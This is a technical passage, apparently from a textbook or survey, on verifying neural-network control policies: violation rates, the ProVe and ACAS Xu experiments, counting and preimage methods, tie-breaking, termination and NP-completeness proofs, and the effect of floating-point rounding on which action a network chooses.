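A refuted property may fail at a few isolated inputs or almost everywhere, and the verdict alone does not show which. Corsi and colleagues therefore report the *violation rate*, the share of the input region's volume where the property fails. The *safe rate* is the share where it holds. The two add up to 100% once no boxes are left undecided.

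While some boxes are still undecided, the totals give a range for the violation rate. For the earlier network with scores $y_0^*$ and $y_1$, the property $y_0^* > y_1$ fails once $x$ is more than 5/6 away from zero, so the true violation rate is one sixth. After 19 boxes, halving has proved the property on 81.25% of the region and found violations throughout another 12.5%. The other 6.25% is undecided, so the violation rate is between 12.5% and 18.75%. Each further round halves the undecided part but never removes it, because no cut falls exactly on 5/6.

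The rate is most useful for broad rules of behaviour, such as "if there is an obstacle close on the left, never turn left". Such a rule covers every target position and every arrangement of other obstacles, and a trained network seldom obeys it in every case. A yes-or-no check would therefore fail most networks without showing which is better.

### The ProVe experiments

Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violation rate predicts danger by training collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. They selected six that reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates on two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right.

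| Violation rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The two columns always fall together, while the reward was the same for all six networks. So the violation rate showed a difference between the networks that the reward, the usual measure of success, did not. A seventh network, which satisfied all 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, had a collision rate of 0.56%. The network selected using just two simple rules was almost as good.

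Corsi and colleagues estimated the "collision rate" by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a published set of dangerous encounters, not by simulating flights. They picked the six networks so that their rates would be spread evenly between 5% and 50%, so the table does not show whether a network at 5% is safer than one at 7%.

Corsi and colleagues tracked the safe rate during training in their robot experiments. It was high at the start, when the untrained robots barely moved, and later rose along with the success rate. It dropped near the end, which they attribute to the robots learning shorter, riskier paths. Networks with equal success rates often had very different safe rates.

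ProVe was 22 times as fast as Neurify on the ACAS Xu properties (1,163 seconds against 25,527), but this comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Property 2 accounts for three quarters of Neurify's total time. Without it, ProVe was about 7.5 times as fast. The median speed-up across the properties is 4.3-fold.

Tools have improved greatly since then. ProVe averaged 159 seconds on property 3, while PyRAT took at most 3.3 seconds in 2026, though on different hardware. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues found that many current tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu. On other reinforcement learning tasks, tools that propagate bounds did consistently better than exact solvers.

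### Is the violation rate an upper bound on failure in use?

Corsi and colleagues say that it is, based on tests in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent rarely met the states in which its network violated the property. Pore and colleagues make the same claim about their surgical robot. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) also make it in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*.

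The violation rate is a share of volume, so it equals the probability of a violation only if every input in the region is equally likely. In the example with a violation rate of one sixth, an agent that spends 80% of its time near $x = 0.9$ takes the wrong action 80% of the time, while an agent that always stays near zero never takes it.

Volume also depends on how the designer measures the inputs. Suppose a network turns the wrong way whenever an obstacle is closer than 0.1 metres, and the region covers distances from 0.01 to 1 metre. The violation rate is then about 9%. If the network takes the logarithm of the distance instead, the same behaviour gives a rate of 50%. The robot's chance of failing is the same in both cases, so the two rates cannot both be accurate estimates of it.

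A correct bound needs one more number. If the agent meets no part of the region more than $c$ times as often as uniform sampling would, then

$$\text{probability of a violation} \;\leq\; c \times \text{violation rate}.$$

Finding $c$ requires knowledge of the environment. ProVe does not require a model of the environment's dynamics, which Mazouni and colleagues list as a feature. This makes the tool easy to apply, but it also means the violation rate contains no information about which states will occur. Which states occur also depends on the agent's own choices. For instance, a robot that wrongly turns towards a wall will spend more time near walls, where the rule applies.

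Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give a better interpretation, which is the probability that a uniformly sampled input violates the property. The CartPole result is still useful because ordinary testing will probably miss violating states that an agent rarely meets, and the agent may run into them after deployment.

### Uses in navigation and surgery

Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated water drone to reach targets without hitting obstacles. One version of the network chose among seven steering actions, and the rules required it to go straight or turn away when an obstacle was near on one side. The best networks reached their targets more than 95% of the time. However, in three training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the networks' average violation rates on the rule for obstacles on the left were 9.3%, 5.3% and zero.

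Pore and colleagues measured the violation rate for policies controlling a simulated surgical arm that pulls fat tissue aside to expose a kidney tumour. They wrote eleven rules requiring the instrument to stay inside a safe workspace, and trained one policy with a penalty for leaving it and another without. The average violation rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The two policies exposed almost the same share of the tumour.

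The penalised policy had one serious weakness that the average doesn't show. Its violation rate was zero on nine of the eleven rules, but 24.4% on the limit that protects the spine. Pore and colleagues note that some violations would do more damage than others and suggest weighting the rules accordingly. Penalising only some of the limits also had side effects, as two policies trained this way broke one of the other rules at every input in that rule's region.

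Both groups considered having a controller check the current readings against the stored list of violating boxes before each move, and block the network's action if the readings fell inside one. Searching the list took less than 0.09 seconds for the drone, which makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. For a robot arm in the ProVe experiments, the search took less than 0.01 seconds at the final violation rates, but would have taken about a second at a rate of 12%.

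The search seems unnecessary for rules like these. The controller already has the readings and the network's choice, so it can check directly whether the rule applies and whether it forbids the action. This takes a few comparisons and covers the parts of the region that ProVe left undecided. The stored boxes are more useful before deployment, when designers can use them to see where to collect more training data.

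### Counting violations

Marzari and colleagues also proved that computing the violation rate exactly is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input, and cuts the box in half if it contains both. On networks with two inputs and 64 hidden nodes, the exact count took three to four hours. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

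Their faster method, CountingProVe, estimates the rate from random paths through the tree of boxes. At each step it cuts the current box so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side, then keeps one side at random. After $s$ cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. Multiplying the volume of its violations by $2^s$ gives an estimate for the whole region, because each violation is still in the box after $s$ random choices with probability $2^{-s}$.

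This estimate is correct on average, even if the cuts are badly balanced, but a single estimate may be far too high. CountingProVe therefore multiplies each estimate by $2^{-\beta}$, for a small positive $\beta$, and keeps the lowest result from $t$ repetitions. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, this lowest result exceeds the true rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, that probability is below 1%. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit for the violation rate.

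CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01% for one ACAS Xu network on property 2, which requires that clear-of-conflict never have the worst score.

Random sampling does better here. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) used a million random inputs to estimate a safe rate of 99.25% for the same network and property in 0.6 seconds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the violation rate between 0.59% and 0.91% with 99% confidence. CountingProVe may still be worth the computing time when violations are so rare that a million random inputs would probably contain none.

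### Mapping the violating region

Neither estimate shows where the violations are. The enumeration paper introduced ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes in which the property appears to hold. It works like ProVe but replaces guaranteed limits on the margin with the lowest and highest values among 3,500 random inputs from each box. It therefore gives a statistical guarantee that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each returned box is unsafe. For the ACAS Xu network above, in 27 seconds it found 2,462 boxes covering 97.47% of the region. For a navigation network with 22 inputs, it found 545 boxes covering 64.72% of the region, compared with a safe rate of 67.59% estimated by sampling.

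PREMAP gives a full guarantee for each piece it returns. It computes a linear lower bound on each margin and keeps the inputs where all these bounds are at least zero. In one example, a network with two inputs chooses among four parking spaces. PREMAP's bound shows that space 1 scores at least as high as space 3 wherever

$$0.33x_1 - x_2 + 0.63 \geq 0.$$

Combining this with the bounds for the other two rivals gives a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, on which no other space scores higher than space 1. PREMAP then splits the input region and repeats the calculation to cover inputs the first polytope missed. Four polytopes covered 95.7% of the inputs where the network chooses space 1, and computing them took 1.1 seconds. An exact method used ten polytopes and took 52 minutes.

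*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) contains the newest comparison of these methods. Their tool, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network chooses the action in question, then trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree divides the region into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that contain only inputs with the right label, and tests most of them again with fresh samples. On two of the three reinforcement learning tasks, this second test reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong from about 3.5% to 0.3%.

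These are the results for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with nine advisories, and for a harder task in which an aircraft joins a formation:

| Task | Method | Pieces | Share covered | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
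| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On the formation task, only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. On CartPole and a simulated moon landing, ε-ProVe was the fastest, but RF-ProVe needed far fewer boxes, which makes its list easier for engineers to inspect.

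RF-ProVe's advantage comes with a weaker guarantee, because its boxes may contain a few inputs where the network takes a different action, while PREMAP's pieces cannot. An error of 0.3% hardly matters to a designer looking for weak spots to retrain, but PREMAP's 78.7% is more useful than RF-ProVe's 90.08% for proving that the network never takes a dangerous action.

All these methods assume that the scores depend only on the current input. The water drone's network had a memory layer, so its choice could also depend on earlier readings, but the rules limited only the current ones. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the violation rate to such networks by measuring the share of memory states that lead to a forbidden action. Many memory states could never arise in use, so its tool, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier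 to recognise the ones that can. If the classifier is 99% accurate, about 20,000 queries give the rate to within 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. That margin is too wide to distinguish a network with a violation rate of 4% from one that never violates the rule.

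## Ties, undecided regions and when a method is sound or complete

A tie between two scores at a single input is enough to stop a splitting method from ever finishing or to make it report a false proof. The arguments here assume exact arithmetic, since rounding is a separate source of error.

### Both tests are sound

The interval order test relies on each true score lying inside its computed interval. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, which introduces a verifier called ReluVal, proves this property. The proof uses the fact that when one input box lies inside another, interval arithmetic gives the inner box an output interval that lies inside the outer box's. A single input is a box of zero width, for which interval arithmetic returns the network's exact output. That output must therefore lie inside the interval of any box that contains the input.

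Now suppose that $u_1 < l_0$ on some box. For every input $x$ in it,

$$y_1(x) \;\leq\; u_1 \;<\; l_0 \;\leq\; y_0(x),$$

so action 0 has the higher score. The argument for margins is even shorter. If a computed lower limit on $y_0 - y_1$ is positive, so is the margin itself. Splitting keeps these proofs valid as long as the smaller boxes together cover the whole region.

Neither test is complete. In the earlier examples, one comparison was true although the exact score ranges overlapped, and one margin was at least 0.5 although its computed lower limit was −0.5. A single test leaves both cases undecided.

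### When splitting ends

Splitting works because the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. Let $w$ be the longest side of a box. For any ReLU network there is a constant $K$ such that interval bound propagation gives each score an interval at most $Kw$ wide. (Replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the layers' matrices together and take the largest row sum.)

Suppose that $y_0 - y_1$ is at least $c > 0$ throughout the region. For any input $x$ in a box, $l_0 \geq y_0(x) - Kw$ and $u_1 \leq y_1(x) + Kw$, so

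$$l_0 - u_1 \;\geq\; c - 2Kw.$$

The test therefore succeeds on every box with $w < c/(2K)$. If the tool always cuts the longest side, all its boxes are that small after finitely many cuts. If $c < 2K$ and each of the $n$ inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the tool needs at most $(4K/c)^n$ boxes.

This guarantee is pessimistic. In the two-action example that took 13 boxes, $K = 3$ and $c = 0.5$, so the method is guaranteed to succeed once boxes are narrower than about 0.083, but boxes of width 0.25 were enough.

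The same reasoning applies to margin bounds, with a different constant, and to never-choose properties. If some other action beats the forbidden action by at least $c$ at one input of a small enough box, it does so by some margin throughout the box.

If a property with strict inequalities holds, a suitable $c$ always exists, because a continuous margin that is positive everywhere on a closed box has a positive minimum. Splitting therefore always terminates when such a property holds, provided that the cutting rule eventually shrinks every side. A tool that kept cutting the same input might never finish.

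ReluVal's paper proves a related result, that the error in the output range shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ when each input is cut into $N$ pieces. (The printed formula combines only the $N$ boxes along the diagonal, but covering a region with $d$ inputs takes $N^d$ boxes.) A user can therefore approximate the range as closely as they like, but this does not guarantee a verdict on every property.

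The paper's worked example requires a steering angle to be less than 20 in one place and at most 20 in another. After one cut, the computed upper limit is exactly 20, which proves that the angle is at most 20 but not that it is less than 20. The inconsistency is harmless here because the true maximum is 16, so further cuts would prove both.

Checking a false property can also end quickly. If the property fails by a definite amount at some input, any small enough box around that input violates it throughout, and the tool can stop and report "refuted". A tool that measures the violation rate has to continue. If the property holds in one part of the region and fails by a definite amount in another, the margin must be zero somewhere in between. Strict tests can neither prove the property on a box containing such a point nor show that the whole box violates it. Cutting exactly at that point doesn't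 help, because the point then belongs to both halves. Measuring the violation rate exactly by this method would therefore never finish for any such property, which is why ProVe needs a stopping rule.

### A tie at a single input

Take three scores on the region from −1 to 1:

$$y_0 = 0, \qquad y_1 = x, \qquad y_2 = -x.$$

Action 1 has the highest score when $x$ is positive, and action 2 does when $x$ is negative. At $x = 0$ all three scores are zero, so the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. Many programs break ties by taking the lowest index, so the agent takes action 0 at this one input, which makes the property "never choose action 0" false.

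A strict splitting test looks for a rival whose lower limit is above 0. After one cut at zero it has the following boxes:

| Box | Limits on $y_1$ | Limits on $y_2$ | Strict test | Non-strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | undecided | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | undecided | proved |

With the strict test, the next round proves the property on the outer half of each box and leaves −0.5 to 0 and 0 to 0.5 undecided. After $k$ such rounds, the two boxes that touch zero are still undecided, each $2^{-k}$ wide. The run never ends, because neither box can be proved while it contains zero, and neither is violated at every point, since action 0 loses everywhere except at zero.

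The non-strict test accepts a lower limit equal to 0, so it stops after one cut and wrongly reports a proof. If the right end of the region is moved to 1.1, halving never cuts exactly at 0, so one box always has 0 strictly inside it. Both rivals have negative lower limits on that box, so even the non-strict test runs forever.

If a property fails only at a single point, its violation rate is zero because a point has no volume. Even an exact rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the property holds.

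ReluVal also runs the network at the midpoint of each undecided box. The first midpoint of the original region is $x = 0$, so running the policy there with its real tie-breaking rule reveals the violation immediately. On the region from −1 to 1.1, no midpoint is exactly zero.

Ties can also fill a large part of a region. Let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $y_0 = h$ and $y_1 = 2h$. Both scores are zero when $x \leq 0$, so under the lowest-index rule the agent takes action 0 on half of the region from −1 to 1. The strict tests cannot classify that half as proved or violated.

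### Which inequality to search for

To check a never-choose property exactly, a solver must search for the inputs at which the agent would take the forbidden action. When the highest score wins, the conditions are:

| Tie-breaking rule | Query for "never choose $i$" |
|---|---|
| Lowest index wins | $y_i > y_j$ for every $j < i$, and $y_i \geq y_j$ for every $j > i$ |
| Highest index wins | $y_i \geq y_j$ for every $j < i$, and $y_i > y_j$ for every $j > i$ |
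| Random choice, or rule unknown | $y_i \geq y_j$ for every $j \neq i$ |
| Action $i$ loses every tie | $y_i > y_j$ for every $j \neq i$ |

In the three-action example, the lowest-index rule gives the query $0 \geq x$ and $0 \geq -x$, which has the solution $x = 0$. The highest-index rule gives $0 > x$ and $0 > -x$, which has no solution. The same network therefore violates the property under the lowest-index rule and satisfies it under the highest-index rule.

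An always-choose property for action $i$ fails when the policy chooses a different action. Under the lowest-index rule, this happens when $y_j \geq y_i$ for some $j < i$, or $y_j > y_i$ for some $j > i$.

If the tie-breaking rule is unknown or might change, non-strict queries are the safe choice. They cover every input at which the violation could occur under any rule, so if they have no solution, the property holds under all rules. They occasionally produce a false alarm at a tie, which the user can check by running the deployed policy on the reported input.

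Using a strict query with the wrong tie-breaking rule can produce a false proof, and a property's wording can lead to this mistake. For example, Katz and colleagues' property 5 for ACAS Xu requires that strong right have "the minimal score". A tie between strong right and clear-of-conflict arguably satisfies this wording, but if the software lists clear-of-conflict first and takes the first minimum, the aircraft gets no turn advisory.

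Some solvers accept only $=$, $\leq$ and $\geq$. Katz and colleagues describe Reluplex this way for simplicity, but note that extensions of the simplex method can handle strict inequalities. An optimiser can handle them too, by replacing each strict condition $y_i > y_j$ with $y_i - y_j \geq t$, leaving the other conditions unchanged, and maximising $t$, the gap variable from the earlier Gurobi query. The strict query has a solution exactly when the maximum is above zero. Requiring a fixed gap instead, such as $y_i \geq y_j + 0.001$, misses every violation by a smaller amount.

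### ProVe's smallest boxes

With a precision setting of $\epsilon$, the matrices that Corsi and colleagues printed in 2021 turn an input range $[a, b]$ with midpoint $m$ into

$$[a,\; m - \epsilon b] \quad \text{and} \quad [m + \epsilon b,\; b].$$

For positive $b$, a violation can lie in the gap between these halves and be missed. In the three-action example, the cut removes everything between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, including the only violation. Action 2 scores at least $\epsilon$ on the left box and action 1 scores at least $\epsilon$ on the right one, so both boxes pass even the strict test. ProVe would stop with a violation rate of zero, which Corsi and colleagues interpret as formal verification of the property.

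Gaps can also hide violations that don't involve ties. If $y_0$ is changed to 0.005 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, action 0 has the strictly highest score whenever $x$ is less than 0.005 from zero, which is 0.5% of the region. The gap covers all of these points, so the reported rate is still zero.

Each further cut adds gaps. For one input between 0 and 1 with $\epsilon = 0.001$, cutting every box for five rounds leaves 3.6% of the region outside all the boxes, and eight rounds leave out about 26%. A real run would usually leave out less, because ProVe stops cutting a box once it reaches a verdict on that box.

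Setting $\epsilon$ to the sensor's precision, as Corsi and colleagues do for their laser scanner, does not remove the problem. Suppose a sensor reports distances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The first cut produces boxes from 0 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 1. Neither box contains 0.50, which the sensor can report.

The printed cut doesn't guarantee that a run ends either. If $a = 0$, the lower half is $[0, (0.5 - \epsilon)b]$, so repeated cuts shrink the box that touches zero but never reduce its width to zero. For example, if $y_0 = 0$ and $y_1 = x$ on the region from 0 to 1, and the property is $y_1 > y_0$, the scores tie at zero and that box stays undecided after every cut. Zero is a common lower limit in robot experiments, where designers often scale distances to lie between 0 and 1. A minimum box size would stop the run, and the released code may well have one, but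 the published pseudocode doesn't include it.

Corsi and colleagues refer to a convergence proof in their supplementary material. In the main text, they use convergence to mean that the algorithm takes a finite number of steps, but a run can do so without checking every input.

With the matrices as printed, a rate of zero means that ProVe found no box where the property fails everywhere inside it, but it guarantees the property only in the boxes where ProVe proved it. Violations may remain in the gaps and in any box that ProVe discarded as too small.

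To fix this, both halves should include the midpoint, and the tool should report boxes that reach the minimum size as undecided. If no box is undecided or violated, the property is proved. If some are undecided, their total volume limits the volume of violations the tool could have missed. Even with a minimum size, the tool may have to check an enormous number of boxes, since dividing each of 12 inputs into 100 pieces produces $10^{24}$.

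Treating the inputs as a finite grid also guarantees that a method terminates. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues do this for their exact count. Their example has two inputs with 101 possible values each, and 8,951 of the 10,201 combinations violate the property. If necessary, their method can split until each box holds a single combination, which either violates the property or does not. They say that a verifier that handles continuous inputs would make the grid unnecessary, but this is too optimistic for the exact count. With continuous inputs, splitting might never finish, because a box that crosses a sloping boundary between safe and violating inputs contains both kinds, and so do some of its pieces after every further cut.

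### Three claims about a box

A splitting tool has to distinguish between a box with no violations, a box with at least one, and a box in which every input is a violation. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe outputs, $f(B)$ the exact set of outputs for a box $B$, and $R$ a computed set that contains $f(B)$ and may be larger.

| Claim | Exact condition | Sufficient condition on $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| No input violates | $f(B)$ and $U$ do not overlap | $R$ and $U$ do not overlap |
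| Some input violates | $f(B)$ and $U$ overlap | $R$ lies inside $U$ |
| Every input violates | $f(B)$ lies inside $U$ | $R$ lies inside $U$ |

As with overlapping score intervals, an overlap between $R$ and $U$ is not enough for the middle claim, but one actual input is.

Marzari and colleagues' exact count uses two queries to separate these cases. If the first finds no unsafe input in a box, the box is safe, and if the second finds no safe input, the whole box violates the property.

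The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues presents two different definitions of a violation as equivalent formulations of one problem. Under the first, a violation occurs if some input in the region produces an output in $\mathcal{Y}$, the set of unsafe outputs. Under the second, a violation occurs if and only if the whole computed output set lies inside $\mathcal{Y}$. The earlier network that chooses the wrong action on one sixth of its region violates the property under the first definition but not under the second.

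A reader who took "no violation" under the whole-set definition to mean "safe" would accept that network. Proving safety requires that the computed set contain no unsafe output. The whole-set condition is useful for helping a splitting tool identify boxes that count fully towards the violation rate. Even there, "if and only if" is too strong when the computed set is larger than the true one, because a box can violate the property throughout while its computed set extends beyond $\mathcal{Y}$.

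The distinction also affects what a tool's list of bad boxes means. ReluVal can divide a region into "secure" boxes, which contain no violations, and "insecure" boxes, which each contain at least one counterexample. The insecure boxes' share of the region is therefore an upper limit on the violation rate. Every point in ProVe's violated boxes violates the property, so their share is a lower limit.

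### Bounds estimated from samples

In 2020, before ProVe, Corsi and colleagues bounded scores by running the network on random inputs from each box and taking the lowest and highest values. They compared this with Neurify, which computes guaranteed bounds, on one network's full input region:

| Method | Width of the output range |
|---|---|
| Neurify | 11 |
| Ten million samples, used as the true width | 0.0091 |
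| Corsi and colleagues' method | 0.0063 |

Neurify's range was sound but about 1,200 times as wide as the reference, so it was almost useless without splitting. The sampled range was about 31% too narrow. The reference also comes from sampling, so the true range may be slightly wider than the reference.

The direction of the error matters more than its size, because a sampled upper limit can be below the true one and a sampled lower limit can be above it. Two overlapping intervals may then appear disjoint, in which case the order test gives a false proof. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method "semi-formal".

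It is possible to limit how often this happens. If any sampled input violates the property, the sampled intervals must overlap, so the test can't pass. When a share $p$ of a box violates the property, the probability of a false proof from $n$ independent samples is therefore at most

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

With the 20 samples Corsi and colleagues used in this comparison, the chance of missing a violation is at most about 82% when the violating share is 1%, but at most about 1% when the share is 20%.

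This explains why sampled bounds can rank networks well even though they can't prove that a property holds. On three ACAS Xu properties, Corsi and colleagues' safe rates were within one percentage point of Neurify's, and their method was several times as fast. A developer with hundreds of trained networks could use it to discard the worst ones, then run a sound verifier on the rest. Sampling can also refute a property, because any violating sample is a real counterexample.

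More samples can support a statistical guarantee, such as the one Marzari and colleagues give for ε-ProVe. If more than 0.5% of a box violates a property, the chance that 3,500 random inputs all miss the violation is below $0.995^{3500}$, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with thousands of boxes, the chance of missing such a violation in any of them stays small. But no finite number of samples can rule out a violation that occurs only at a single point.

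### Why exact solvers can be complete

Reluplex can decide the three-action tie that box splitting cannot. The scores in that example are linear, so the query with $0 \geq x$ and $0 \geq -x$ is a linear problem with the single solution $x = 0$. A linear solver finds a lone point as reliably as a large region. For networks with ReLU nodes, Reluplex can divide the problem by node state, which gives a finite number of cases, whereas box splitting has no limit on the number of pieces.

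Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex's rules are sound in both directions. Any input they return as a solution satisfies the query, and if every branch ends in a contradiction, no such input exists. The second claim holds because no rule discards a solution. Rearranging the equations preserves their solutions, any tightened bound follows from the existing ones, and splitting a ReLU node into active and inactive cases covers every possible value.

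They call a method complete if, from any starting problem, some finite sequence of steps leads to an answer. One such sequence splits every ReLU node whose state is undetermined, then solves the resulting linear problems with a version of the simplex method that cannot cycle.

This definition does not rule out a solver that applies the rules in a bad order and never reaches an answer. Katz and colleagues therefore show separately that their practical strategy terminates. It does so because it limits how many times each ReLU node can be repaired and uses a terminating simplex strategy between repairs.

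Completeness in this sense holds for ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. The 2017 program had a time limit, so it left some properties undecided, and it used floating-point arithmetic, so its soundness was not fully guaranteed.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs.

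Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, $1 - x$ computes "not", and

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies every one.

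This leaves the problem of restricting real-valued inputs to 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added ReLU nodes that were supposed to force each input close to one of these values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that they do not. The added nodes compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon),$$

and the proof requires the result to be between 0 and $\epsilon$. At $x = 0.5$ the result is 0 for any small $\epsilon$, so the condition allows an input halfway between true and false. Sälzer and Lange replace the expression with

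$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

They also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP, so the theorem holds even though both halves of its original proof had gaps. Katz and colleagues used a satisfying input as the certificate, but did not show that one exists with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of each ReLU node. Fixing these states leaves a linear problem that is solvable in polynomial time and, if it has any solution, has one of manageable length.

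Sälzer and Lange go on to show that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their construction also works for choosing between two actions. For a puzzle with $n$ variables, each an input between 0 and 1, and three different variables in every clause, let

$$y_0 = \sum_i \big|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_{j1} - q_{j2} - q_{j3}), \qquad y_1 = \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

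Here $q_{j1}$, $q_{j2}$ and $q_{j3}$ are the terms of clause $j$, and two ReLU nodes compute each absolute value. At an assignment that satisfies every clause, $y_0 = n/2$, so action 0 wins by ½.

Now suppose that no assignment satisfies the puzzle. For any input, let $D$ be the sum of the distances from each value to the nearer of 0 and 1. The absolute values add up to $n/2 - D$. Rounding each value gives an assignment that fails some clause. Before rounding, that clause's three terms add up to at most $D$, so the clause lowers $y_0$ by at least $1 - D$. Therefore $y_0$ is at most $n/2 - 1$, and action 0 loses by at least ½.

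Finding out whether this policy ever takes action 0 therefore solves the puzzle. Ties don't cause the difficulty, because action 0 either wins by ½ somewhere or loses by at least ½ everywhere.

The result concerns the worst case. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU nodes is fixed. Splitting on all 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network could in principle require $2^{300}$ cases, but Reluplex needed far fewer. For the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested, the deepest chain of splits averaged at most 69 per property, and the largest total was about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

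## Rounding error and the network as it runs

The proofs so far treat scores as exact real numbers. A deployed network computes them in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The errors are usually tiny, but they can change the chosen action when scores are nearly tied.

### How two scores swap order

Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits. It has to compute two scores:

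$$y_0 = 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, \qquad y_1 = 100 + 0.6.$$

| Calculation | $y_0$ | $y_1$ | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 101.6 | 100.6 | 0 |
| Three digits, left to right | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| Three digits, small terms first | 102 | 101 | 0 |

If the computer adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100, then loses each later 0.4 the same way. If it adds the small terms first, their sum is 1.6, which is large enough to change the rounded total. The two programs implement the same formula but choose different actions.

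The usual format in machine learning has 32 bits and keeps about seven decimal digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of rounding error in this format with SoftSign, an activation function that computes $x/(1+|x|)$. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The second denominator should be 16.00000286, but the format cannot store that number, so the program rounds it up to 16.00000381 and divides by slightly too much. If a policy network applied SoftSign to its last layer and two actions had these inputs, the rounding would rank them in the wrong order.

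Libraries add terms in different orders depending on the hardware and on how they speed up the calculation, so the same network can choose different actions on two machines.

Large scores make the problem worse because larger floating-point numbers are further apart. Adding the same amount to every score can therefore change the choice, which never happens in exact arithmetic. The Seaquest agent from earlier had values of about 15 and an average gap of 0.04 between its two best actions. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 15 are a millionth apart, so rounding would rarely matter. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that some AI chips use, they are 0.0625 apart. Two scores with a gap of 0.04 would then round to the same number more than a third of the time, and the action would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

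### A margin of 2e

A large enough margin protects the order. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the score that the program computes for action $i$, and suppose that it is always within $e$ of the exact score $y_i$. If $y_j - y_i > 2e$, then

$$\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_i \;\geq\; (y_j - e) - (y_i + e) \;=\; (y_j - y_i) - 2e \;>\; 0.$$

In the worst case, rounding lowers the winner by $e$ and raises the loser by $e$. A margin of exactly $2e$ could therefore end in a tie.

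To prove "never choose $i$" with this safeguard, a solver searches for an input where

$$y_i \geq y_j - 2e \quad \text{for every } j \neq i.$$

If no such input exists, some rival beats action $i$ by more than $2e$ at every input. Adding $2e$ instead of subtracting it would miss narrow violations. In a weighted-sum proof whose weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of margins must exceed $2e$ instead of zero. The weighted sum in the earlier three-action example was 0.1, so its proof holds for any rounding error below 0.05 per score.

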